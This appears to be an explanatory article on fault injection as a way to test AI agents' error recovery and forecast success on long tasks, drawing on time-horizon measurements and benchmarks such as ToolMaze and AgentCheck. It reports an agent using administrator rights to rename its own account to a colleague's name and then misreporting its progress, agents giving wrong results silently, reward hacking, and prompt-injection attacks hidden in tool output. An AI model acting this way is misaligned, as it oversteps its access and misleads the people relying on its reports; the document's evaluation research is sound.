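# Fault injection as a test of AI agents' error recovery and a predictor of success on long tasks

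## Why recovery is tested in short episodes

Fault injection is a testing method in which an evaluator deliberately breaks part of a system and observes how the rest responds. To test an AI agent, the evaluator might make a tool call fail or insert a plausible but wrong number into a result, then check whether the agent notices the problem and fixes it. Evaluators would also like to use these tests to predict how well agents will do on long tasks, because tasks that take days are too slow and expensive to run often, while a recovery test can take minutes.

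### An early mistake in a long run

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent in a simulated software company made an early mistake and never recovered. Its task was to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, over the company chat, where to find a code repository, then to clone the repository and start a server. Instead of looking Alex up in the directory, the agent used its administrator rights in the chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing cloned and the account still under the wrong name.

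Only two of the agent's 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. Evidence of the mistake appeared on screen twice, but the agent didn't act on it either time. Rolling the agent back to an earlier point would have helped only partly, because the company's records would still have listed the wrong name.

An agent here is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. The harness is the software around the model, which runs the tools, manages the model's context, and may offer retries or checkpoints. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, so any test result reflects both the model and the harness. A trajectory is the full record of a run, including its messages, tool calls, results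 and changes of state.

The terms fault, error and failure come from dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with systems that people can justifiably trust. A fault is a cause, an error is the wrong state it produces, and a failure is the task going wrong because of that state. In the example, the fault was the decision to rename the account. The errors were the altered record and, later, the agent's false belief that it had reached Alex. The failure was the missing repository and server. The agent could still have recovered between the first error and the failure, which was most of the run.

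A gap of that size seems to be common in runs that fail. In 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, Wang and colleagues found that the original fault occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The visible symptom appeared after a further 67% of the run. Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't be used to estimate how often agents make similar mistakes and fix them.

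### How long a task agents can finish

The usual measure of performance on long tasks is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced it at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. It then runs the agent on the same tasks, fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%. The first suite had 170 tasks, chosen to capture skills that software engineering and research require.

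A time horizon measures how hard a task is and gives little indication of how long the agent will run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may get through a week of human work in much less than a week. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

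Counting the agent's steps instead can also mislead because, as Wang and colleagues point out, repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. A long trajectory may therefore reflect a difficult task or only a struggling agent. Wang and colleagues call a task long-horizon when success depends on the agent keeping track of earlier work, respecting dependencies between parts, or recovering from problems.

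METR's estimates have risen quickly and become less certain. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger suite of 228 tasks and put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The next month, it put the model's successor, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take that figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

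METR had too few tasks hard enough to defeat the model. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR places a model's ability between the tasks it can solve and those it cannot, so once the model solves some of the hardest tasks, little remains to set an upper bound. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people an estimated eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR called the suite nearly saturated and said it would have to design longer tasks. From May, its time-horizon page carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing suite.

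METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, models would be able to finish tasks four times as long as the best model can now manage in a little over seven months.

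The estimate of a working week is rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

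The figure also comes mainly from tasks with clear goals and automatic scoring, and agents do less well on ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents working alone succeeded on 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Both rates had at least doubled since March.

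### What a long evaluation costs

Even METR's older suite, mostly tasks that took people eight hours or less, was slow to run. METR launches six runs of every task, around 1,000 in all. In theory these take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks for each model because infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and staff have to check suspicious runs for reward hacking (satisfying the scoring without doing the intended work).

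Individual runs can also be long or expensive. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, allows runs of up to eight hours, and runs of Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending business, exceed 20 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another METR experiment, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model and each could spend up to $10,000 per run on computing and operating costs.

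At that ceiling, directly measuring an agent's success rate on one such task would cost about $1 million for a single model in a single harness. An estimate accurate to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about a hundred runs if the true rate is near one half. Running them in parallel would save time but not money, and each run would still take just as long. Each new model release would require another set of runs.

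### Why small errors matter

Long tasks are hard for agents partly because there are so many chances to make a mistake. METR observed in the post announcing its time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for single steps.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Assume that each step is correct with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that one wrong step ruins the run. The chance of success over N steps is then p multiplied by itself N times:

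P(success) = p^N

With p = 0.99, the chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps. It is about 37% over 98 steps, the number of actions in the renamed-account run, and about 0.004% over 1,000 steps. With p = 0.999, it falls below one half at 693 steps. In general, the chance of success reaches one half near 0.69/(1 − p) steps, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of run that an agent has an even chance of completing.

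The hazard, 1 − p, is the chance that a run fails at the next step, given that it has not failed yet. Researchers dispute the calculation's assumption that the hazard is the same at every step.

The formula is usually too pessimistic about real agents because it treats every error as fatal. A coding agent that writes a faulty function, runs the tests, reads the error message and corrects the function has lost only a little time. The debugging work that METR takes as its model of a long task consists mostly of this cycle. Two agents with the same error rate can therefore have very different chances of success over a thousand steps, and telling them apart requires measuring the rate at which each repairs its errors.

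Independence is doubtful too. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had a 50% chance of success, six successes in six runs would occur on only about one task in 64. Much of the risk of failure evidently comes from particular tasks that contain something the agent cannot handle, rather than from a small, equal chance of failure at every step. This matters for fault injection because an agent that recovers well from one kind of fault may be unable to recover from another.

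### From dependable computing to agents

Long before language models existed, engineers in dependable computing developed ways to handle rare and damaging failures. They saved a system's state so they could return to it, compensated for actions already taken, and kept spare components. Software fault injection tests these protections by introducing faults on purpose, so engineers don't have to wait for something to break. Natella, Cotroneo and Madeira published a survey of this work in 2016. Chaos engineering applied the same idea to cloud services, with tools such as Chaos Monkey that disrupt virtual machines, containers or network links to test whether a service degrades gracefully.

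The inherited methods are harder to apply to agents. A conventional program can safely repeat a request because the repeat is identical and the receiving system can discard duplicates. Wang and colleagues note that an agent's model writes the request anew, so the second version may differ from the first and not be recognized as a duplicate. An ordinary integrity check also will not detect a stored fact that is intact but false.

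In *ChaosLLM*, Iannillo (2025) applied fault injection to agents that call tools. The software places a layer between the agent and each tool without changing the agent's code. The layer can make a tool unreachable, delay its reply, leave the request unanswered, or return a wrong answer. An unreachable tool is an explicit fault, meaning the agent sees an error message. A wrong answer in the proper format is a silent fault, because nothing marks it as wrong. Iannillo used two kinds of wrong answer, one obviously scrambled and one slightly altered, and compared each result with a clean run, in which the agent does the same task with no fault injected.

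The experiment tested three OpenAI models on five small tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill with a tip, for a total of 225 runs. All 45 runs with slow replies ended correctly, as did 37 of the 45 with scrambled answers. With slightly altered answers, the number fell to 20, and in nearly all the other runs the agent gave a wrong result without mentioning a problem.

Fifteen of the 45 runs with hanging tools ended correctly, but Iannillo found that in all 15 the agent never called the blocked tool and worked out the answer unaided. A correct final answer therefore does not show that an agent recovered from a fault, or even that it encountered one.

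Each run had a limit of 60 seconds, so all 225 would fit into less than four hours even if run one after another. Short episodes are attractive because an evaluator can repeat them, vary the fault, and test a new model on the day it appears. But the tasks needed only about one step, and each fault lasted for the whole run, whereas most faults in real services soon pass. No agent had to carry a wrong belief through 81 further turns, or discover on the third day that a file from the first was bad. It is therefore unclear whether recovery measured over minutes can predict robustness over days.

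## What must be measured to forecast a long run

To forecast a long run from short tests, an evaluator must estimate the chance of surviving many errors from what happens after one. Wang and colleagues give a simple method in an appendix to their study of failed runs. They chose its numbers for illustration, and the figures calculated from it below are also illustrations, not estimates of how any real agent performs.

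### Three states of a run

At any step, a run is in one of three states. It is clean while it contains no uncorrected error, contaminated while it contains one, and failed once the damage is irreversible. (A "clean run" in an experiment is something different, because it may still contain the agent's own mistakes.) The chances of moving from one state to another are the same at every step:

| State now | Clean next | Contaminated next | Failed next |
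|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here q is the chance that the agent introduces an error, r is the chance that it repairs an existing one, and b is the chance that the error becomes a failure. The renamed-account run became contaminated when the agent changed its own name, and it stayed contaminated until it ended.

Applying the table once per step to a run that starts clean gives its chance of survival. Wang and colleagues set q at 0.03 and b at 0.05. If r is 0.25, after one step 97% of runs are clean and 3% are contaminated. After two steps, 94.8% are clean, 5.0% are contaminated and 0.15% have failed. After 100 steps, about 64% have not failed. If the agent never repairs anything (r = 0), that figure is about 11%.

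A surviving run may still contain an error, so survival does not guarantee success. At step 100, fewer than half of the surviving runs are error-free with r = 0, compared with about nine in ten with r = 0.25.

### From repairs to a long-run hazard

For long runs, a short formula gives nearly the same answer as the full calculation. Once a run is contaminated, the error persists until the agent repairs it or the run fails. At each step, the odds of repair against failure are r to b, and steps on which neither happens don't change those odds. The chance that the agent eventually repairs the error is therefore

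R = r/(r + b)

New errors appear at a rate of about q per step, and a share 1 − R of them end in failure. This gives the approximate hazard:

hazard ≈ q(1 − R)

With r = 0.25, R is 83% and the approximate hazard is about 0.005 per step, compared with 0.0046 from the full calculation. The approximation is slightly high because it ignores the time a run spends contaminated, when new errors don't count in the three-state model. It works well for long runs in which the agent resolves errors much faster than it makes them. Over 100 steps with no repair, it predicts 5% survival instead of 11%, because a fatal error takes 20 steps on average to end the run.

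Small differences in recovery matter much more over 1,000 steps. Survival is about 1% with r = 0.25 and about 7% with r = 0.5. Doubling r raises R only from 83% to 91%, but it cuts the share of errors left unrepaired from 17% to 9%, and that share determines the hazard. Evaluators who want to forecast long runs should therefore report the unrepaired share precisely enough to distinguish 1% from 2%.

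Faster repair also has a limit in this example. If the agent repaired 95% of errors on the very next step and the other 5% were fatal, only about 23% of runs would survive 1,000 steps. Reaching 80% would require fewer or less dangerous errors. Halving b has nearly the same effect as doubling r, so a harness that makes mistakes less damaging, for example by keeping backups, can raise the forecast survival rate even if the agent notices them no sooner.

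### Recovery rates need error rates

Fault injection estimates R but not q, the rate of natural errors (mistakes the agent makes itself), because the evaluator decides when the fault occurs. Engineers who test fault-tolerant computers face the same problem. They use "coverage" to mean the chance that a system handles a fault once one has occurred, and they have to combine it with the rate at which faults occur in use.

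Forecasting success on a long run therefore requires an error rate as well as a recovery rate. Suppose one agent makes an error on 3% of steps and repairs 95% of them, while another makes an error on 0.5% of steps and repairs only 75%. Their hazards, or chances of an unrepaired error per step, are 0.0015 and 0.00125, so the second agent is slightly more likely to finish a long run despite its much lower recovery rate.

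Real agents can also rank differently by recovery rate than by the number of errors they leave unrepaired. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied natural errors in recorded runs of computer-use and web tasks. Two AI models proposed annotations, and three researchers checked them. An error counted as recovered if the agent resolved it without outside help before the recording ended. On computer-use tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors and Kimi K2.5 from 60.9%. But Sonnet made 343 errors in 339 runs, while Kimi made 271 in 343, so Kimi left slightly fewer errors unrepaired per run, about 0.31 against Sonnet's 0.35. The difference is small, and the two sets of runs didn't cover exactly the same tasks.

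Chen and colleagues' survey reports a more extreme case from a 2025 comparison of three models correcting their own reasoning without outside feedback. GPT-3.5 was right 66% of the time and corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model was right 94% of the time but corrected only 16.7%. If neither model changed any right answers to wrong ones, GPT-3.5 would still have been wrong on about 25% of questions after correction and the strongest model on about 5%. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are harder to fix. If that also holds for agents, an evaluator can't simply combine the recovery rate of last year's model with the lower error rate of this year's.

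Measuring q requires marking the mistakes in ordinary runs. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for 2,518 trajectories in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. The software figure happens to match Wang and colleagues' illustrative value of q.

The definition of an error affects both q and R. Rahman and colleagues counted a step as wrong only if it changed something, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and took the run away from any path that could still solve the task. Also counting typing mistakes that the agent corrected at once would raise both q and R. Either definition could give a sensible forecast, but only if q and R are measured with the same one.

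Estimating the repair rate r requires checking whether the original error is gone, which labels on individual steps don't show. An agent can take a reasonable step while relying on a file that it corrupted earlier. In the software runs, the step after a wrong one was correct about 60% of the time, but r may not be 0.6 because a correct step can leave the earlier error in place. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the final step was correct when judged on its own.

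The error rate q doesn't need to be measured very precisely. Observing about 100 independent natural errors would give q to within roughly 20%, which would take about 3,300 steps at an error rate of 3%. These steps could come from many ordinary runs, as long as the tasks resembled those in the forecast.

### Errors the agent never repairs

So far, every error has had the same chance of repair. Suppose instead that 10% are silent and the agent never repairs them, while r applies to the other 90%. With r = 0.25, the hazard becomes

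0.03 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.167) ≈ 0.0075

Doubling r for the repairable errors reduces this only to about 0.0055. The effect over 1,000 steps is large:

| | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate hazard, all errors repairable | 0.0050 | 0.0027 |
| Survival at 1,000 steps | 1.0% | 7% |
| Approximate hazard, 10% never repaired | 0.0075 | 0.0055 |
| Survival at 1,000 steps | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Even if the agent fixed every visible error immediately, silent errors would keep the hazard at 0.003, and only about 5% of runs would survive. Further progress on visible errors would then barely raise the survival rate for runs of this length.

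The choice of faults can therefore bias a forecast in either direction. An evaluator who injected only repairable faults would find that the agent with r = 0.5 recovered from 91% of them, and would forecast a hazard of 0.0027, half the true value. If half of the injected faults were silent, the average recovery rate would give a hazard of about 0.016, three times the true value. To avoid this bias, the evaluator can estimate a natural error rate and a recovery rate for each kind of error, multiply each error rate by the share of those errors that the agent fails to repair, and add the results.

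Whether an error stays silent depends partly on the environment. In Rahman and colleagues' software runs, agents failed to catch the first mistake through their own reasoning 76% of the time, yet they still solved the task in 72% of the runs that contained one. Failing tests and error messages alerted them to problems they had overlooked. In computer use, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to poorer feedback. The 72% and 19% are success rates for whole runs, so they don't directly estimate R, but they are a strong reason not to use a recovery rate from software engineering to forecast computer use.

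### How many faulted trials

Long tasks leave little room for unrepaired errors. At q = 0.03, a run of 1,000 steps contains about 30 natural errors. If u is the share that the agent fails to repair, and each of those ends the run, the chance of success is approximately

P(success) ≈ e^(−30u)

To reach a success rate of 80%, the agent must recover from more than 99% of its errors (u can be at most 0.74%).

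The simplest way to demonstrate this is to run many independent trials, each with an injected fault, and see no failures. If the unrepaired share were 0.74%, an agent would complete n trials without a failure with probability 0.9926^n, which falls to 5% at about 400 trials. About 400 trials without a failure would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the unrepaired share is below 0.74%. If there were one failure, the same conclusion would require about 640 trials.

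The number depends heavily on the target:

| Target success with 30 expected errors | Largest unrepaired share | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3% | 130 |
| 80% | 0.74% | 400 |
| 95% | 0.17% | 1,750 |
| 99% | 0.034% | 8,900 |

The number of trials needed also grows in proportion to the number of errors expected. A task ten times as long, with the same error rate and an 80% target, would need about 4,000 trials. Butler and Finelli found the same kind of problem in a more demanding setting, concluding in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that standard statistical methods would require exorbitant amounts of testing to establish the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

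An agent that left only 0.1% of errors unrepaired would succeed on about 97% of the long runs, but it would fail the 400-trial test about one time in three, because passing requires a perfect record. A failure therefore wouldn't by itself show that the agent was unreliable, and the evaluator would often need to run more trials.

The saving over direct testing is also smaller than the difference between minutes and days might suggest. An evaluator could show an 80% success rate with the same confidence by observing 14 long runs, all successful. Those runs would contain about 420 natural errors, almost the same number as in the fault-injection test. Fault injection removes most of the uneventful steps between recoveries, but the evaluator still has to observe about as many recoveries.

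How many steps fault injection saves depends on how often the agent makes errors on its own. At q = 0.03, the 14 long runs would take 14,000 steps, while the 400 faulted trials would take 6,000 if each took 15 steps. If the agent made an error only once in 1,000 steps, a run with 30 expected errors would be 30,000 steps long, and 14 of them would take 420,000 steps. The fault-injection test would still take 6,000. It can also finish sooner because the evaluator can run hundreds of short trials at once, while the steps of a long run have to happen in order.

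Very short trials could overstate the share of errors that agents leave unrepaired. Duan and colleagues found that the median recovery took two steps on computer-use tasks and three on web tasks, but the slowest took 78 steps on computer-use tasks and 48 on web tasks. A trial that stopped after 15 steps would miss some late repairs. If the target is an unrepaired share below 1%, missing even a few could determine whether the agent meets it.

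The trials also need to cover many tasks and faults. Four hundred repetitions of the same timeout on the same task would mostly show how the agent handles that timeout. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others, which suggests that repeated trials on one task can be much less informative than the same number spread across many tasks.

### The assumptions behind the forecast

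All of these figures depend on assumptions about real runs:

- **Constant rates:** q, r and b stay the same from the beginning of the run to the end.
- **Independent errors:** one error doesn't make another more likely, and the agent's chance of repairing one doesn't depend on what happened to the others.
- **Realistic faults:** the agent responds to injected faults as it would to its natural errors.

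Constant rates imply that a long run has a half-life, the number of steps over which its chance of surviving falls by half. In the three-state example, this is about 150 steps with r = 0.25 and 270 with r = 0.5. Ord (2025) proposed the same pattern for METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, with task length measured in human working time. He presented it as a simple baseline for measuring departures.

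In February 2026, Ord changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he cites an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard survival curve whose hazard can rise or fall. For every model, the best fit had a falling hazard. If agents really became less likely to fail as they worked, a forecast based on the early part of a run would be too pessimistic.

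But a falling curve doesn't show that the hazard falls within any one task. Suppose half of the tasks have a constant hazard of 0.001 per step and the other half have a constant hazard of 0.01. The average hazard starts at 0.0055, but by step 500 nearly all the runs on the harder tasks have failed, so the average among the surviving runs is about 0.0011. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the same curve fitted by METR can often come from tasks whose hazards fall, stay constant or rise.

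Differences between tasks also matter for the forecast. In this example, about 31% of runs would survive 500 steps, but an evaluator who applied the initial average hazard of 0.0055 to every task would predict only 6%. Forecasting each type of task separately and then averaging the chances of success is safer than averaging the hazards first.

Repeated runs can help resolve the ambiguity. If the hazard is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task involve as much risk as one run of an equally difficult two-hour task, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that the long one does. When Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's data, the evidence favoured a rising hazard for the five strongest models in the older release, while in the newer release the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test relies on assumptions that can't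 be verified from the data, including that difficulty is distributed similarly among short and long tasks. To settle the question, Zhao suggests stopping the same task at several points, repeating each version, and injecting errors to separate the effect of recovery from other causes.

Evaluators can also test the three-state model against recorded runs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) describes software that groups an agent's steps into states, counts the moves between them, and estimates the chance of reaching success or failure. The software then checks whether also knowing the previous state improves the prediction, and whether the timing of successes fits the estimated chances. If either check fails, the paper recommends dividing the data before combining the counts. On the held-out halves of seven controlled datasets, the predicted success curves were off by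 at most 5.3 percentage points. The paper leaves tests on raw trajectories from real agent benchmarks for future work. Silent errors would be particularly difficult to handle because features such as tool types and error codes may look the same in clean and contaminated runs.

The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful. In Rahman and colleagues' software runs, the chance of a wrong step rose from 3.0% after a correct step to 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, it rose from 5.3% to 58.1%. Difficult tasks could explain some of this, since they produce more mistakes throughout a run. But Wang and colleagues cite a study of repeated runs that accounted for both the model and the task. In that study, an unusual tool call was associated with a 22.7-percentage-point increase in the chance that the next call would also be unusual.

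A forecast that assumes errors are independent can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability falls faster with task length than independent errors would imply, and attributes this to errors that make later errors more likely. But clustering can also help. If the 30 errors in a long run came in three groups of ten, and fixing the cause of a group repaired every error in it, the agent would need only three successful repairs. It could then miss 7.4% of the groups and still succeed on 80% of runs, and about 40 trials without a failure would be enough to show that its miss rate is no higher than that. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether natural errors tend to share a cause before choosing the number of trials.

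Duan and colleagues also found a gap between repairing errors and finishing a task. Among runs that contained errors, agents completed 60.0% when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired some, and 20.6% when they repaired none. The low rate after partial recovery fits the idea that one remaining error can ruin a run. But some unrepaired errors were harmless, and 40% of the runs with complete recovery still failed. Rahman and colleagues likewise found no single decisive mistake in about 43% of failed runs. A forecast of success therefore has to include the chance that an agent fails without making an error that annotators can identify.

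An agent may also repair injected faults more easily than natural errors, because it has less reason to doubt its own decisions. If an agent passed the 400-trial test but left 2% of its natural errors unrepaired, its chance of finishing the 1,000-step task would be about 55%, below the 80% target.

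## Choosing the faults

The choice of faults can bias a forecast, so an evaluator has to decide which kinds to inject and how much weight to give each.

### What a fault can look like

Faults differ in whether the agent sees an error message, how long they last, how often they occur, whether they affect reading or writing, and whether they occur with other faults. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) tested a silent fault by asking agents for the current population of India and replacing the tool's figure for 2024 with one from the 2011 census. The table shows what other faults could do to the same request, and to a request to save a file.

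| Kind of fault | Normal response | Response with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 1.43 billion (2024) | 504 Gateway Timeout |
| Silent (a wrong reading) | 1.43 billion (2024) | 1.21 billion (2011) |
| Transient, on a single call | 1.43 billion (2024) | First call: 503 Service Unavailable. Second call: 1.43 billion (2024) |
| Transient, repeated | 1.43 billion (2024) | First three calls: 429 Too Many Requests. Fourth call: 1.43 billion (2024) |
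| Permanent | 1.43 billion (2024) | Every call: 410 Gone |
| A write that never happened | "File saved", and the file exists | "File saved", but there is no file |
| Several together | 1.43 billion (2024) | 1.21 billion (2011), and a second tool for checking the figure returns 404 Not Found |

After a transient fault, the agent only has to try again, and the harness can often do this for it. In AgentCheck, Llama 3.3 70B handled 3 of 10 timeouts correctly by itself and all 10 when its harness retried failed calls. Retrying also raised its score on denied permissions from 3 to 10, probably because each fault affected only one call. A real service would usually keep refusing until someone changed the permission. After a permanent fault, the agent has to find another route or stop and explain why it can't continue.

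A silent fault is a useful test only if a careful agent could notice it. The stale population figure came with its year, and two of the five agents that Mazumder and Lia tested pointed out that it was old. Without the year, an agent would have had little reason to check. But if the clue is too obvious, such as a negative number of items in stock, the test may make an agent look more careful than it is.

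Writes are harder to test than reads because a tool's report can differ from what happened. The tool can confirm a save it never made, or report a timeout after the save has gone through. Retrying after such a timeout could do harm, for instance by sending a payment twice.

To create the first case, the injector must block the real action and still return the usual confirmation, which not every injector can do. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP-Injector, which sits between agents and tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two. It can return an error message in place of a real call, but it creates wrong answers by altering the tool's real reply, so any write has already happened by the time the agent sees the altered reply.

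### ToolMaze

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks, such as finding a share price in euros, that agents attempt with simulated tools. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four faults, which combine explicit or silent with transient or permanent. Transient faults affect only the first call to a tool, while permanent ones affect every call. Some tasks have a single route to the answer, and others offer substitute tools or alternative chains of tools. Where there are substitutes, the fault affects whichever one the agent tries first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck.

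An agent recovers, by ToolMaze's definition, if it retries after a transient fault, takes another route, or stops when no route is left. The recovery rate is the share of runs with a fault in which it does so, whether or not it finishes the task. These are the averages for nine models:

| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81% | 38% |
| Silent | 28% | 18% |

In the runs behind these averages, the prompt warned the agents that tools might fail or return unexpected data. With the standard prompt, which lacked this warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks without a fault, 49% with a transient explicit fault, and about 6% with a transient silent one. The warning raised its success rate to 75.5% with the explicit fault and 28% with the silent one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it raised success with transient silent faults from 7% to 43%. An evaluator who wants a realistic forecast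 should therefore use the prompt the agent will have in deployment.

Zhu and colleagues also compared six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For each tenfold increase in size, the success rate without injected faults rose by 17.9 percentage points, but the recovery rate rose by only 4.9. They conclude that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly with size than ordinary task execution, and that it may need its own training.

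Six models are too few to establish that ratio. They come from four developers, so the fit can't separate the effect of size from other differences between the models. Two of them are from the same family, Qwen3.5, and one is about eleven times the size of the other. The larger model's success rate without faults was 0.5 points higher in one set of runs and 6.5 points higher in another, while its recovery rate from permanent explicit faults was 5.5 and 7.1 points higher. For this pair and this fault, recovery improved at least as much as success without faults.

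Other evidence on model size is also inconclusive. Iannillo and colleagues compared two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. They detected no difference in how much of its normal score each version kept under faults, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

ToolMaze's harness contained an unintended fault. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports that models sometimes requested several tool calls in one reply. The harness ran only the first but kept the whole reply in the record, so the skipped calls, including any writes, later looked to the model as if they had run. The paper fixed the harness and extended the transient silent fault from one call to two. An agent can catch a one-call fault by repeating the call and comparing the answers, but a two-call fault can give the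 same wrong answer both times.

### Fault intensity and range

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) varies both how often faults occur and which kinds occur. Tool calls fail 7.5% of the time at the light setting, 17.5% at medium and 27.5% at heavy. The light setting has timeouts, delays and empty responses, and the heavy one adds changed data formats, hard rate limits and cascading failures. If an agent did worse at the heavy setting, an evaluator couldn't tell whether the cause was the number of faults or their kind.

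Gupta tested only the medium setting, against a baseline without faults. Agents using a simple loop of reasoning and action recovered from 38 of 47 explicit faults (81%). Agents that also reviewed their own failures recovered from 35 of 52 (67%), but the difference could be due to chance. In separate runs with one kind of fault at a time, success ranged from 98.75% with timeouts to 93.75% with rate limits. With 80 runs for each kind of fault, that is a difference of only four runs. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are also old.

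When an evaluator injects faults into a fixed share of calls, agents that make more calls encounter more faults. Iannillo and colleagues tested three agent frameworks, one of which encountered 8.6 faults per run on average, while the others encountered 2.3 and 1.8. The first framework also lost more of its score, but this doesn't show that it handled each fault worse. To compare how well agents handle faults, an evaluator can fix the number and position of the faults, as ToolMaze does. A forecast for a long run still has to include the number of calls, because more calls bring more faults in deployment too.

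AgentCheck covers 12 types of fault, with ten scenarios for each. Four types are failed calls, such as timeouts and denied permissions. Four are bad data: stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty answers. The rest are attacks, such as instructions hidden in a tool's output. AgentCheck records a clean run, then replays it with a single tool response changed. The table gives the number of scenarios each agent passed, out of 40 in each group:

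| Agent | Failed calls | Bad data | Attacks | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (same in both harnesses) | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

The bad-data scenarios were the hardest group for every agent and account for most of the differences among the top three totals. But Mazumder and Lia wrote these scenarios themselves, and they say the findings should be treated as a hypothesis. Small differences in the totals also mean little, because the Llama agent passed 77 scenarios in one run and 72 in a separate baseline run.

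In AgentCheck, an agent passes a timeout scenario if it admits that the call failed and doesn't invent an answer, even if it never completes the task. The score therefore doesn't measure how often agents recover. Reporting the failure and stopping is right when the agent has no other way to complete the task. But an agent that did this at every timeout could get a perfect score on these scenarios and still fail a long task that it could have finished by retrying.

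### Blocked routes, combined faults and faults outside the tools

Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Hell or High Water*, tested agents on permanent faults that left another way to complete the task. The agents answered 830 database questions by searching a library of 4,450 functions. Every question had at least two solutions that used different functions. The benchmark disabled the first function an agent tried and returned a message that the function was unavailable and the agent should try a different one.

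Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 41.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 60.5% to 38.4% for GPT-4o. The main problem was finding the alternative. In more than half of each model's failures, the right function never appeared in its search results. When the prompt listed only the three functions needed, Qwen 2.5 lost little accuracy. The difficulty of a permanent fault therefore depends largely on how hard the alternative is to find, which an evaluator should report along with the recovery rate.

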